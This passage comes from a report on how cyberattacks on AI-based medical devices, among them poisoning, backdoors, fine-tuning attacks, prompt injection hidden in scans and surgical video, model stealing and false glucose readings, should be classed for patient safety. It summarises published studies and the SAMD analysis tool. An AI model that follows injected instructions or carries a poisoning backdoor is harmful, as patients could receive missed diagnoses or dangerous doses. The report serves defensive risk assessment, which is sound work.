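Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* tested this on a form of training in which several participants, such as hospitals, build a shared model without pooling their records. With the largest number of malicious participants in the experiment, accuracy on ECGs fell from 89% to 34%. Targeted poisoning, which corrupted less of the data, had a much smaller effect. It may still be at least as great a threat, because a manufacturer that tests its model before release would hardly miss a fall to 34% but could well miss a fault that affects only a few patients.

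Backdoors are especially hard to find because the model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose in advance. In *SCOUT* (2025), a poisoned medical text classifier was 92% accurate, while the attack succeeded every time. With the best of five defences, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's medical advice changes when an attacker controls the data used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. They used real patient notes from MIMIC-III, a large hospital database, and fine-tuned several language models on harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a dangerous combination of drugs for 0.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers and for 60% after fine-tuning on poisoned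 ones. The share of patients for whom it recommended vaccination fell from 99.5% to 20%.

The poisoned models still did well on standard medical exams. On one widely used set of questions, the model that recommended dangerous drugs scored 80.2%, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. A manufacturer that relied on general benchmarks would have released it. However, Yang and colleagues found that poisoning left traces in the weights of an open model, which might help with detection. Adjusting those weights weakened the attack on some tasks but had little effect on others.

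It is less clear how much data an attacker must corrupt. Yang and colleagues had to poison a substantial share of the examples, and the attack generally grew stronger as that share rose. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government agency's summary of a study by Alber and colleagues, reports that a small amount of false medical text in a popular training dataset was enough to produce harmful models. The two findings are compatible, because Alber and colleagues corrupted a general dataset for training language models, while Yang and colleagues corrupted the much smaller set used for fine-tuning. Neither study provides much evidence about the small numerical models in most of today's devices.

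The insulin adviser's manufacturer retrains the model on data from users, so anyone who can create an account can contribute data. A few false accounts among 10,000 honest ones would probably have little effect on the average patient's dose. They could affect doses more in an unusual group with few real users, such as very young children. The manufacturer would notice this only if its test data included enough patients from that group.

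Poisoning is provisionally safety-relevant. It could move to the lower class if the model's output does not affect care, or if the manufacturer can show that the corrupted data never reached a released version.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on models that follow instructions written in ordinary language. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as a patient's note or the corner of a scan, and the model may follow it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or to calculate anything. Like adversarial inputs, prompt injection changes the model's output but not the model itself.

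*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four commercial models that accept both images and text. The attacks were made without access to the models' weights and used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue samples. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant of the four, missed 17% without an attack and 57% with one. Some of the hidden text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content did not solve the problem. Instructions to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing successful attacks from 65% to 28%.

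The same approach works on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and asked questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a needle remained in the patient. They then added a false status message to the picture. They assumed the attacker could alter the video or text on its way to the model but could not access the model itself.

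| Model | Accuracy without an attack | With a false message throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% |

A message in only the last frame cut o4-mini-high's accuracy to 39%. Surgeons might notice a strange message on the screen, so Zhang and colleagues also disguised it as a routine equipment readout. The disguised message reduced o4-mini-high's detection of bleeding from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious one did. The two Gemini models resisted the disguised message much better.

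These figures come from only ten clips per task, or thirty for one task, and most clips lasted about half a minute, while real operations take hours. All four models were general-purpose versions from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence of such attacks in practice.

Few devices on the market today seem to be exposed to prompt injection. A conventional cancer detector processes words in an image as pixels and cannot follow them as instructions. Authorised devices apparently don't use generative AI yet, so the attack mainly concerns future products and the unregulated tools that hospitals use alongside their devices. Where prompt injection is possible and clinicians use the output for diagnosis or treatment, the flaw is provisionally safety-relevant. If the model only drafts appointment letters, a lower class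 may be justified.

### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack makes a device unavailable, for example by flooding its server with requests or encrypting its files. The attacker needs to know almost nothing about the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also describes a method specific to machine learning, in which polluted data slows a model or stops it from working.

An attack that makes a device unavailable is not always effectiveness-only, even though the device gives no wrong answers. The stroke tool is a clear exception. For the insulin adviser, the class depends on whether patients have a substitute. A patient with a written dosing plan can manage for a day without the app, but one who has relied on it for years may not know how much to inject. Chase and colleagues describe the harm from an unavailable cloud service as indirect and latent, and recommend contingency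 plans.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council also warns of cascading failures where one AI system feeds another. If a triage tool goes down and a scheduling system treats the missing output as "nothing urgent", the loss of availability in the first system causes a wrong output in the second.

### Model stealing, model inversion and membership inference

Three other attacks extract information without changing how the device works. An attacker can often carry them out as an ordinary user by sending many inputs and studying the outputs.

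In model stealing, the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy that behaves much like the original. The obvious victim is the manufacturer, which loses a competitive advantage. In model inversion, the attacker already knows that a person's data was in the training set and uses the model to infer sensitive details about that person. Membership inference only establishes whether someone's data was in the training set, but that alone can be sensitive. If the manufacturer trained the insulin adviser's model only on data from people with diabetes, anyone who confirms that a particular woman's data was included learns that she has diabetes.

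All three are provisionally data-only. The Health Sector Coordinating Council mentions that an attacker could use personal information to cause someone physical harm, but that harm would come from a separate act, such as blackmail or assault, in which the device would play no further part.

Defences against privacy attacks can create safety risks. A developer can make membership inference harder by adding random noise during training or by giving less precise outputs. The Health Sector Coordinating Council notes that the noise involves a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A cancer detector trained with noise might miss a few more tumours.

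### When a privacy attack is the first step

Attacks on privacy can have effects beyond the data class. Chase and colleagues point out that attackers carry out some attacks only to learn about a model, so they can develop another attack that achieves their real aim.

Model stealing is the clearest example of an attack that enables others. With a good copy, an attacker who could previously only send inputs and read answers can work almost as if they had the original's weights. They can develop an adversarial input on the copy, in private and with as many attempts as they like, and then use it on the real device. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says that a copy can support any of the other attacks, although it lists model stealing only under privacy.

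Stolen patient data can also help an attacker tamper with treatment. The attacker in *ROAST* can read other information on the patient's phone, including what the patient has typed in, and uses it to choose false readings that fit the rest of the record. This breach of confidentiality helps the attacker get a wrong insulin dose past the checks. Chase and colleagues also mention that attacks similar to membership inference could extract API keys, which are passwords that programs use with one another. If a key lets its holder change data on the server, the attacker may not need to fool the model.

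One objection is that every flaw would then become safety-relevant, because almost any information could help an attacker. For example, a leaked staff directory makes it easier to send a convincing fraudulent email, which might yield a password, which might give access to the server that holds the model. If such indirect help were enough to make a flaw safety-relevant, no flaws would remain in the data-only class.

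Secrecy also may not protect a model much. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes attacks that start from publicly available models of brain recordings and carry over to private models built on them, without querying the private models. If a manufacturer builds on a public model, an attacker may therefore already have much of what stealing the private model would provide. Prompt injection and changing a glucose reading from 110 to 260 don't require a copy of the model either. In such cases, a flaw that allows model stealing adds little to the danger.

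In other cases, though, stealing a copy of the model helps an attacker a lot. Jia and Liao's waveform succeeded 82% of the time on the model they had, but as little as 31% of the time on a model of another design. Even an imperfect stolen copy could make up much of the difference.

A reasonable compromise is to move a privacy flaw into the safety-relevant class only if the security team can name the next step of the attack, show that the device leaves a route open for it, and explain why the stolen information makes a real difference. For example, if someone can steal the cancer detector's model but the detector accepts only scans digitally signed by the hospital's own scanners, the attacker has no way to use the copy against a patient, and the flaw can stay in the data class. If the detector accepts files from anywhere, the copy makes it much easier to alter a scan invisibly, so the theft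 flaw belongs with the input flaw in the safety-relevant class. The manufacturer may still be able to prevent the combined attack by fixing either flaw.

The leaked staff directory fails this test because the later steps are guesses that would apply to any company. The test's main weakness is that it covers only the routes the team knows about. A manufacturer should therefore record which closed route each data-only decision relies on, and review the decision when a new connection or newly discovered flaw opens that route.

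### Provisional classes

The table gives a starting class for each attack and the condition that would most often change it.

| Attack | Property lost | Provisional class | Condition that would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Integrity of an output | Safety-relevant | Nobody acts on the output, or an independent check catches the error before treatment |
| Data poisoning | Integrity of the model, sometimes availability | Safety-relevant | The output has no bearing on care, or the corrupted data never reached a released version |
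| Prompt injection | Integrity of an output, sometimes confidentiality | Safety-relevant | The model's text plays no part in diagnosis or treatment |
| Denial of service | Availability | Effectiveness-only | Patients need the output quickly and have no workable substitute |
| Model stealing | Confidentiality | Data-only | The device has an open route for altered inputs, and a copy makes the attack much easier |
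| Model inversion | Confidentiality | Data-only | The recovered details help false readings pass as genuine, and a route for them is open |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Data-only | A specific further attack on the device depends on knowing whose data was in the training set |

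## How a flaw in connected equipment reaches the model

Several of the provisional classes depend on whether an attacker can reach the model's input. The route is often a peripheral device made by another company, such as a glucose meter or camera. In false data injection, an attacker uses such a device to feed altered or invented measurements to a model already in use.

The same flaw in a peripheral device can be minor on its own and dangerous when a model uses the device's data. Suppose an attacker can change the readings that a glucose meter sends to a phone, but not the number on the meter's own screen. If the patient uses the phone only as a diary and doses herself by the screen, the attack corrupts only the diary. If the phone passes the readings to the insulin adviser, the attacker can influence her dose. Similarly, tampering with a camera's picture matters much more if software uses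 the picture to measure a patient's breathing than if a guard uses it to watch a car park.

### One component or the whole system

Much of the research on this problem comes from a group at the University of British Columbia. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, argue that assessing each component alone can rank flaws in the wrong order. In their example, an attacker can change data on a patient's glucose meter but can only read data on the patient's phone. The meter's flaw looks much worse when the two are assessed separately. But the phone's records of meals and insulin doses help the attacker choose false readings that the app will accept, as in *ROAST*, which makes the meter's flaw more dangerous.

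They make the same point about insulin pumps. If a stranger can see a pump's commands but not change them, the risk is low for the pump by itself. But they rate the risk as high for the whole system, because someone who sees the commands can cause the same wrong dose with fewer or smaller changes to the readings.

Assessing the whole system is harder because nobody assembles it until after the sale. One company usually puts the parts together in cars and industrial plants, but many medical devices are connected to other equipment by the patient or hospital, and each may choose different equipment. DreaMed Advisor Pro, an authorised app that advises people with diabetes on insulin, works with any approved finger-prick meter and with nine models of continuous glucose sensor. If it also had to work with 20 phones and 5 pumps, there would be 900 combinations, not counting those with finger-prick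 meters.

No manufacturer will test every combination of meter and app, so each component still needs its own assessment. The meter's manufacturer knows best how an attacker could alter a reading, and only it can repair the meter. But it can't know what every app will do with the reading. The app's manufacturer has to work that out, and can do so once for all meters by asking what would happen if the incoming reading were false.

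### False readings in a glucose-management system

Elnawawy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment on glucose data. DreaMed's model is confidential, so they used a published model that predicts a patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, measured about every five minutes for eight weeks. They tested a separate model for each patient and one trained on all six.

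The hypothetical attacker could change only the readings from the continuous sensor, by exploiting a known weakness in its Bluetooth link to the phone. The attacker could read the meals and insulin doses recorded on the phone but not alter them, and did not know how the model worked. The attacker aimed to make the model predict high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low, so that the patient would receive unnecessary insulin. A software toolkit searched for false readings that would have this effect. Each had to be above the threshold for high glucose (125 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient and 180 after a meal) and no higher than 499, the highest level in the data.

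Before the attack, the models' predictions were typically wrong by about 18 milligrams per decilitre. The attack increased the error considerably, and the models often predicted high glucose for patients who did not have it. The table gives the range across patients.

| True glucose level | Wrongly predicted as high, fasting | Wrongly predicted as high, after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
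| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

These rates are less surprising than they look because every false reading was already in the high range, so even a good model would tend to predict high glucose from it. A simple dosing formula would make the same mistake, as it would with the reading of 260 from an unwashed finger. An unattacked model with a typical error of 18 would also put some normal levels above the threshold. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accepting unchecked input is dangerous than that machine learning has a special weakness.

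The attack's effect varied widely between patients. After meals, it turned 28% of one patient's low readings into predictions of high glucose, but all of another's. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that a richer history makes some patients' models harder to fool, although they did not test this and had only six patients. If they are right, a manufacturer that tests an attack on an average patient could badly underestimate its effect on others.

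The experiment also left several steps untested. The model predicted glucose levels but did not calculate doses, so the overdose is a plausible but unmeasured consequence. The set-up used a model, a dataset and the toolkit, but no actual meter, phone or pump, and the Bluetooth step relied on earlier research. In 2024, the researchers knew of no real attack on such a system. Even so, a flaw that lets someone change sensor readings is clearly relevant to patient safety when a system uses those readings to set insulin doses.

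### What makes a device "susceptible"

The 2024 study also examined 20 authorised devices from 13 specialties. Elnawawy and colleagues reported in their conference slides that 16 of the 20 were vulnerable to attack after deployment. The following year, Mitra and colleagues published a table of 15 devices, 12 of which were also in the earlier survey. They found that 11 of the 15 were susceptible to false data injection, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

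The researchers did not attack any of these products. They assessed each one on paper, in four steps:

1. They identified the type of model from public documents. If the manufacturer had not disclosed it, they looked for published models that did the same job and made a best guess.
2. They searched the research literature for an attack on that type of model.
3. They listed the equipment and connections that the device could use.
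4. They searched for a known flaw in that equipment that would let an attacker carry out the attack.

A device is "susceptible" in this sense if someone has attacked a similar kind of model and some compatible equipment has a suitable flaw. The models may be only loosely similar. For d-Nav, the insulin-dose adviser, Mitra and colleagues cite an attack on a system that coordinates charging in electricity grids. About half of the model types in their table are guesses, which can change. For the diabetes app WellDoc BlueStar, the 2024 study listed an image-recognition network and an attack on models that read retinal photographs, although the app processes numbers. The 2025 table instead lists a model based on decision trees.

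According to the slides, the researchers also assumed that a device did not check its input for malicious data unless the manufacturer said it did. Some of the "susceptible" devices may therefore have undisclosed defences. The four remaining devices may still be vulnerable, because the search for flaws was not exhaustive. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that a published attack on a type of model shows only a potential risk, not that a particular device is vulnerable.

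The fourth step, finding a flaw in the equipment, is probably the easiest to believe. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other networked devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. The surveys also found a flaw that a component assessment would miss. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, takes its images from a particular camera. The researchers found no known flaw in the camera itself, but it came with a computer that ran Windows 7, which had several. The vendor had decided not to patch one of them because it assumed most users would move to Windows 10. The manufacturer of IDx-DR had considered a wide range of security risks in its own software, but not in the camera's computer.

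The count of 11 in 15 is therefore a reason to examine these devices more closely. It can't be used to estimate the share of all authorised devices that an attacker could exploit, because the researchers chose the 15 for variety and for the amount of public information about them.

### What public summaries leave out

Mitra and colleagues also read the published summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the FDA. For over 65% of the devices, the summary described either no method of security assessment or one that the researchers considered inadequate. The corresponding figure in the 2024 study was over 80%. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but newer ones increasingly do.

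The 2024 slides call methods that assess the device in isolation "inadequate", and list TIR57, IEC 81001-5-1 and the FDA's premarket guidance of the time as examples. A manufacturer could therefore have followed TIR57 and still been counted among the failures. This seems harsh because the TIR57 process can cover connected equipment, but a team can also follow it and assess only its own product, which is what the researchers object to.

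The summaries that mention no method are even harder to interpret. They contain only what can be released publicly, and manufacturers keep many technical details confidential. A company may have assessed its device thoroughly and given the results only to the regulator, while another that names a respected standard may have assessed its device badly. So the review is good evidence that a hospital or outside researcher usually can't tell how a manufacturer assessed a device, but weak evidence that most manufacturers did no assessment.

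### STPA-Sec, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is a method for analysing the whole system. It extends an older safety method, STPA, which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, even if no individual part has broken. STPA-Sec adds an attacker who may cause that failure deliberately. Its five steps would look roughly like this for the insulin adviser with a pump:

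1. **Losses.** The team lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the death or serious injury of a patient. It can also include the loss of private data. If it lists only injuries, the rest of the analysis will ignore flaws that merely expose records.
2. **Hazards.** The team identifies conditions of the system that could lead to those losses. The patient may receive more insulin than she needs, or go without insulin that she does need.
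3. **Control actions.** These are the commands and decisions by which one part of the system affects another. The model recommends a dose, the app sends it to the pump, and the pump delivers it.
4. **Unsafe circumstances.** The team works out when each action would be dangerous. Delivering three units is reasonable if the patient's glucose is 260, but not if it is really 110 and the app has received a false reading. The team then looks for every place where an attacker could falsify the reading, including the meter, the phone and the connections between them.
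5. **Constraints.** The team writes rules that would prevent the unsafe action or limit its effect. For example, the app must confirm which meter sent a reading, and the pump must not exceed a set amount of insulin in an hour without the patient's approval.

The word "hazard" can cause confusion because in step 2 it means a condition of the system, close to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation. In their analysis of d-Nav, Mitra and colleagues call hypoglycaemia the hazard and the injection of excess insulin the control action that causes it. Under ISO 14971, severe hypoglycaemia would be the harm. A security team that uses STPA-Sec therefore has to translate its results into ISO 14971's terms before adding them to the safety file.

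In their analysis of d-Nav, Mitra and colleagues considered an attacker who enters through a known, unpatched flaw in the patient's home Wi-Fi router. The attacker first uses the model to infer details about the patient, then alters the glucose readings on their way to the server, so that the model calculates too high a dose. The method can reveal a risk that the companies that make the app, the meter and the pump could each miss even after assessing their own product carefully, because none of them supplies the router.

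STPA-Sec identifies ways in which an attack could lead to harm, but does not estimate how likely each one is. It also covers only the components and connections in the team's diagram. To make omissions less likely, *SAM* (Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues) provides a general diagram based on 20 authorised devices. It has six elements: the patient, a sensor, an actuator such as a pump, a clinician, an interface such as a phone, and the model. The analyst removes any that do not apply. For example, a program that interprets heart tracings has no actuator, because a clinician provides the treatment.

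### How SAMD automates the search

The fourth step requires the most security knowledge, which many developers of medical models lack. Existing software for STPA-Sec helps analysts organise their work but leaves them to find the attacks themselves. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, May 2026) presents a tool that automates much of this search.

SAMD needs four inputs: a diagram of the system, a description of what the device does and what data it uses, the type of model with its known weaknesses, and a general outline of how attackers proceed. A manufacturer already knows what type of model it uses, but an outside analyst may have to infer it with another tool, which Dharmalingam and Mitra describe in *MedAIScout*. MedAIScout works out the likely type from a description of the device and then searches for published attacks on similar models. Mitra and colleagues report that, in tests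 on five authorised devices, it found relevant attacks for four. For One Drop, a glucose-monitoring product, it found a study of falsified readings at mealtimes.

SAMD then works in three stages. In the first, two language-processing models search the device's documents for the technologies it uses, such as Wi-Fi, an operating system or an external software library. SAMD discards any name that does not appear word for word in the documents, which removes technologies the models have invented.

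In the second stage, it looks up each technology in the CVE database, a public list of known flaws maintained by MITRE, and retrieves the ten newest entries. A language model, GPT-4o, then decides whether each flaw could let an attacker insert, change or fake the data the medical model uses. In the third stage, GPT-4o writes an attack scenario for each remaining flaw, from the attacker's first research to the effect on the patient.

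Hallajiyan and colleagues applied SAMD to five authorised products: d-Nav, IDx-DR, ABMD (which measures bone density from CT scans), KIDScore D3 (which assesses embryos for fertility treatment) and Oxehealth Vital Signs (which measures pulse and breathing from video). In one scenario for IDx-DR, an attacker uses a flaw in image-viewing software to alter retinal photographs, causing the model to misjudge the severity of eye disease. The manufacturer could respond by requiring proof that images are unaltered, or by telling clinics not to use that software.

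The tool took about three minutes for IDx-DR, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Judging the quality of its results requires knowing what each of the three main figures measures.

| Reported figure | What it measures | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Technologies named in the documents that SAMD found | 30 of 30 |
| 63.2% | Flaws kept by the filter that people confirmed as usable for false data injection | 36 of 57 |
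| 95.3% | Scenarios that two other language models judged correct in every step, averaged over the five devices | About 32 of 36 |

The 100% measures how well SAMD reads documents, and the documents were incomplete. None of the five sets mentioned firmware, the basic software built into hardware, and the set for KIDScore D3 mentioned only two technologies. A manufacturer with full access to its own designs would get a longer list of technologies and probably find more flaws.

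The 63.2% means that about one in three of the flaws SAMD kept was a false alarm. That is tolerable in a tool for first selection, because a person can reject a false alarm in a couple of minutes. A missed flaw is more serious. The filter discarded 108 of the 165 flaws retrieved. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked 22 of the discarded flaws at random and found none usable for false data injection, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If the filter had wrongly discarded 12 of the 108, a random check of 22 would still have missed all 12 about one time in 20.

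The limit of ten entries per technology may cause SAMD to miss more flaws than the filter does. The limit favours new flaws, and 35 of the 36 confirmed ones dated from 2025. An old flaw that the vendor never repaired, like the one in the Windows 7 computer attached to the IDx-DR camera, could easily be too far down the list for SAMD to retrieve. Old flaws matter because hospitals often keep equipment for many years.

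### A language model as judge

The 95.3% makes the results look better than they were because it averages five scores equally, even though they cover different numbers of scenarios. Four scores were 100%, including the one for KIDScore D3, which had only one scenario. The fifth was 76.5%, for IDx-DR, which had 17 of the 36 scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, about 32 of 36 were correct, or 89%.

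GPT-4o wrote these scenarios only for the 36 flaws that people had confirmed. Without that check, SAMD would also have written scenarios for the 21 false alarms. If all 21 of those scenarios were wrong, about 32 of the 57 scenarios, or 56%, would have been correct.

The judges were two more advanced language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scenario counted as correct only if both judges accepted every step. This rule was strict, but the judges mainly checked whether the scenario's text agreed with the descriptions of the device and the flaw, and whether it involved false data injection. A scenario can pass these checks and still fail in a real clinic, for instance because the device rejects the altered image. The judges may also share blind spots with GPT-4o, the model they were judging, particularly o3, which also comes from OpenAI.

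People did assess a few scenarios, one for each device, to choose between three language models. They found 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps correct. This score is for single steps, so it can't be compared directly with a score for complete scenarios. Hallajiyan and colleagues report no test of whether human experts would agree with the model judges on all 36 scenarios. They cite other research for the claim that such models judge about as well as people, but still recommend that a person review the final results. Newer models would probably write and judge scenarios better, but a manufacturer would need the same comparison with human experts before relying on them.

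### What the filter may miss

SAMD's filter in effect sorts flaws by whether they matter for safety. It prompts GPT-4o to reject a flaw that only discloses information, only makes a system unavailable or can't lead to altered data. These criteria suit a tool for finding false data injection, but using them to assign safety classes would cause several kinds of mistake.

Most importantly, SAMD's filter conflicts with the group's own 2024 argument that a flaw that looks minor alone can become dangerous in the system. The example was read access to a pump or phone, which the attacker in the glucose experiment relied on. SAMD is designed to analyse the whole system, but its filter considers each flaw separately and would probably discard this one, because reading data does not change it.

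The glucose-monitoring product Dario, one of the 15 devices in the 2025 survey, is a real example. The advisory *Dario Health USB-C Blood Glucose Monitoring System Starter Kit Android Application*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes a flaw that could expose users' personal and health information. A second flaw, a lack of encryption, could let someone read or change data in transit, according to its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The filter's wording would exclude the first flaw and keep the second, although an attacker could use the two together. HIPAA Journal reports that the manufacturer has fixed the flaws.

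The filter would also reject flaws that only make a system unavailable, such as one that shuts down the stroke-triage tool, although the resulting delay could injure a patient. It could also reject a flaw that lets an attacker command an insulin pump directly, because the instructions concern data that the model uses and the pump is downstream of the model. That would be a serious omission, since controlling the pump is the most direct way to cause an overdose.

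The check of 22 discarded flaws could not have revealed any of these mistakes. The reviewers looked for flaws that could be used to inject false data, so they would have counted a dangerous disclosure flaw as correctly discarded. Hallajiyan and colleagues do not say how many of the 108 discarded flaws only disclosed information or only made something unavailable.

A manufacturer could keep most of the tool's speed and avoid much of this problem by having the filter record a reason for each rejection. Flaws that affect availability or the pump would go straight to the safety team. For a disclosure flaw, an analyst would check whether the information could help an attacker use one of the flaws that SAMD kept in the same system. With Dario, the analyst would consider the exposed records and the missing encryption together before labelling the record exposure data-only.

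## From a wrong output to patient harm

Once a security team has shown that an attacker could change a model's output, the safety team has to judge how badly this could harm patients, because a wrong output is not itself an injury.

Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, treat missed diseases and false alarms as hazardous situations rather than harms. If software misses a woman's cancer, another test may still find it, or the tumour may grow so slowly that the delay makes no difference. In the formula P(harm) = P₁ × P₂, P₁ is the probability of the wrong output and P₂ is the probability that the wrong output leads to harm. Severity is a separate judgement of how bad the injury would be.

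### The five-step severity scale

Manufacturers usually rate severity on a scale of five levels. The names below come from ISO/TR 24971, the official guide to applying ISO 14971, as Haimerl and Reich reproduce them. The definitions follow the FDA's 2016 guidance, which uses the same levels, and the examples concern the insulin adviser.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | The patient doubts an odd recommendation and pricks her finger again |
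| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment | She feels shaky and drinks some juice |
| Serious (or major) | Injury that needs professional treatment | A paramedic has to raise her glucose |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | A long seizure damages her brain |
| Catastrophic (or fatal) | Death | She dies of hypoglycaemia in her sleep |

A single overdose could end at any of these steps, so it is better to record each outcome separately with its own probability. Many patients who take too much insulin will feel shaky, and very few will die. If the team always chose the worst conceivable outcome, it would rate nearly every flaw in an insulin device as catastrophic, and the scale would not help anyone decide what to fix first. Choosing the most common outcome instead would lead the team to rate most overdoses as minor and overlook the deaths.

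Some methods need numbers instead of names. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) gives its five steps cost factors of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Its scale adds "moderate" between minor and major, and has no separate step for death. The top step is "critical", which covers life-threatening illness, so a "critical" rating is the highest on this scale but the second highest on the other.

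The factor of ten between severity levels is a convention. Manufacturers often set probability levels a factor of ten apart too, so that one step down in probability offsets one step up in severity. This spacing is convenient, but it implies that ten major injuries are as bad as one critical injury. Clinicians could reasonably disagree, and they should decide on the factor before they know which flaw they are rating.

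### The type of error and the time to correct it

Haimerl and Reich show how much the type of error matters by imagining one screening test used in four settings, with the same error rates in each.

- If the disease quickly becomes critical, a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.
- If another test is likely to find the disease anyway, a missed case is still bad but less so.
- If the disease is mild and develops slowly, missing it does fairly little damage.
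- If the disease is slow but a positive result leads to a biopsy or a risky treatment, a false alarm is the worse error.

A team that considers only missed disease could underrate an attack that makes healthy people look ill. Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, added false tumours to lung scans and showed the scans to three radiologists. The radiologists thought that all of the false tumours required some follow-up and that about a third required immediate surgery or a biopsy. Surgery and biopsies carry risks, and the patients would have gained nothing from them.

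A wrong dose can injure a patient in fewer steps than a wrong diagnosis can. A diagnosis usually leads to more tests and at least one conversation with a doctor before treatment starts, whereas a dose may go straight into the patient. Whether the dose is too high or too low also matters, because too little insulin usually leaves more time to notice the error than too much.

The more urgent the condition, the less time there is to correct any of these errors. If the clinic discovers after a month that an attacker has tampered with its cancer detector, it can rerun the stored scans and recall the patients whose tumours the detector missed. Most will have lost a month, which may not change their treatment much. The hospital with the stroke-triage tool can't do this in time, because the brain tissue has died by the next morning. Recalling patients also depends on having the original scans. If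 the attacker altered the archived files, rerunning them would produce the same wrong answer.

Some effects are irreversible even if staff discover the error quickly. A surgeon can't put back a healthy piece of lung.

### Risk categories for software

Regulators also sort whole products by how much harm a wrong output could do. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a framework in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. It places software in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's situation is and what the software's information is for.

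| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information "drives" management if it guides the next step, such as which patient a specialist sees first, and "informs" management if it only adds to what the clinician knows. The stroke-triage tool would probably be in category III, because stroke is critical and the tool sets the order in which specialists see scans. It would be in category IV if a doctor immediately based treatment on its diagnosis.

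European law uses different classes but a similar logic. Haimerl and Reich explain that under Rule 11 of the device regulation, software that supports diagnostic decisions is at least in class IIa. It may be in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could seriously or irreversibly worsen a patient's health.

These categories are a useful starting point for judging severity, but like the FDA's "moderate-risk" label, they describe the whole product rather than its individual flaws. A flaw in a category IV product may change only the colour of a button, while a category I product may contribute to a death if a hospital relies on it for more than its manufacturer intended. The international framework also covers only standalone software, so it doesn't fully describe what happens when the insulin adviser sends its dose to a pump.

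### Haimerl and Reich's formula

Developers commonly report accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. Haimerl and Reich examined 30 papers on medical classifiers with two possible answers, all from the year to November 2022, and found only one that took the cost of different errors into account. They propose judging a classifier by its expected risk:

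ER(s) = w_FP · N · FPR(s) + w_FN · P · FNR(s)

- s is the threshold, the score above which the model reports disease.
- P is the number of people who have the disease, and N is the number who do not. Both should reflect the population in which clinicians will use the device, since developers often train models on data with far more sick people.
- FPR(s) is the false-positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the model reports as ill.
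- FNR(s) is the false-negative rate, the share of ill people whom the model misses. It equals 1 minus the sensitivity.
- w_FP and w_FN are the costs of one false positive and one false negative. Each combines the severity of the possible harm with the chance that the error leads to it, so P₂ is part of the cost.
- ER(s) is the expected risk, or the total cost that the errors would probably cause.

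When a developer is choosing a threshold, only the balance between the two types of error matters. Haimerl and Reich express this balance as a risk ratio:

c_FN = (w_FN · P) / (w_FP · N)

If c_FN is 1, the greater harm from one type of error exactly offsets its rarity. A ratio of 10 corresponds roughly to one step on the severity scale.

Their numerical example uses invented error curves rather than a trained model. They chose the threshold as if the ratio were 1, then calculated the expected risk if it were actually 10. For the best of their four hypothetical classifiers, the expected risk was 1.98 times as high as it needed to be. A lower threshold would have cut missed cases from about 4% to under 1% but raised false alarms from about 4% to 15%.

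The headline increase of 196% comes from the worst of the four classifiers. It is less useful than it looks, because the same curves show that the "optimal" threshold for that classifier would report disease in about 96% of healthy people, and nobody would use such a test. The example still shows that a developer who ignores the consequences of errors can choose a badly unsuitable threshold.

### The version for several diagnoses

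Many models choose between more than two answers. Wiggerthale and colleagues extended the method to these models in September 2026, with a score called weighted balanced accuracy:

WBA_n = (ER_max − Σᵢ Σⱼ p_ij · ĉ_ij) / ER_max

- n is the number of possible answers.
- p_ij is the share of people with true condition i to whom the model assigns answer j.
- ĉ_ij is the cost of that mistake multiplied by how common the condition is. It equals d_i · c_ij, where d_i is the share of patients who have condition i and c_ij is the cost for one patient.
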